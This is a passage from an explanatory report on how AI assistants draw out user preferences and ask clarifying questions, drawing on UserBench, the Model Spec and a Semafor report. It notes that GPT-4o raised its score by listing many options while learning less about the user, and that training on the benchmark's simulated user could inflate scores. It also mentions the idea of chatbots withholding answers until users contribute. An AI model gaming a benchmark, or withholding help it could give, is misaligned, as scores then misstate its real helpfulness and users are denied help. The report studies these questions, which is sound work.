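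The models mostly used the search tool correctly, but only 24% to 29% of their messages to the user asked about a preference the user actually had. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because the models often repeated themselves or drifted off topic. Claude uncovered the most preferences but didn't get the highest score, so it also had trouble using what it learned.

When agents could recommend several options and receive credit for the best one, GPT-4o's score more than doubled to 0.71. But it uncovered only 15% of the user's preferences, down from 27%, including those the user volunteered. It covered more possibilities instead of learning what the user wanted. A short list of hotels may be a good response to a vague request, but the user still has to compare them.

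Developers have released much stronger models since these tests. Higher scores on UserBench might not mean a model is better at helping real travelers, because *UserRL* (2025) uses the same simulated user in a training environment. A model trained there could learn how this particular user gives hints.

Drawing out preferences also isn't always worth the effort, as the shopping experiment by Dong and colleagues showed.

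### Questions in general assistants

A general assistant handles tasks as different as trivia questions and travel bookings, so its developer can't set one rate of asking clarifying questions that suits every request. The guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec, described at the start, is close to the break-even rule, but the model has to estimate for itself how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

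The rule treats the user's effort in answering as a drawback, but that effort may also have benefits. Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has started asking users clarifying questions. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described this as "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back." He added that future chatbots might withhold a response until users contributed ideas, though Anthropic has no current plans to do this. Semafor doubts that users want the extra friction, and gives no figures for how often Claude asks or how people respond.

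In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked answers less carefully after being asked questions, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary clarifying questions make people think harder. Asking people for their own ideas might have a different effect, since coming up with ideas takes more thought than answering a multiple-choice question.
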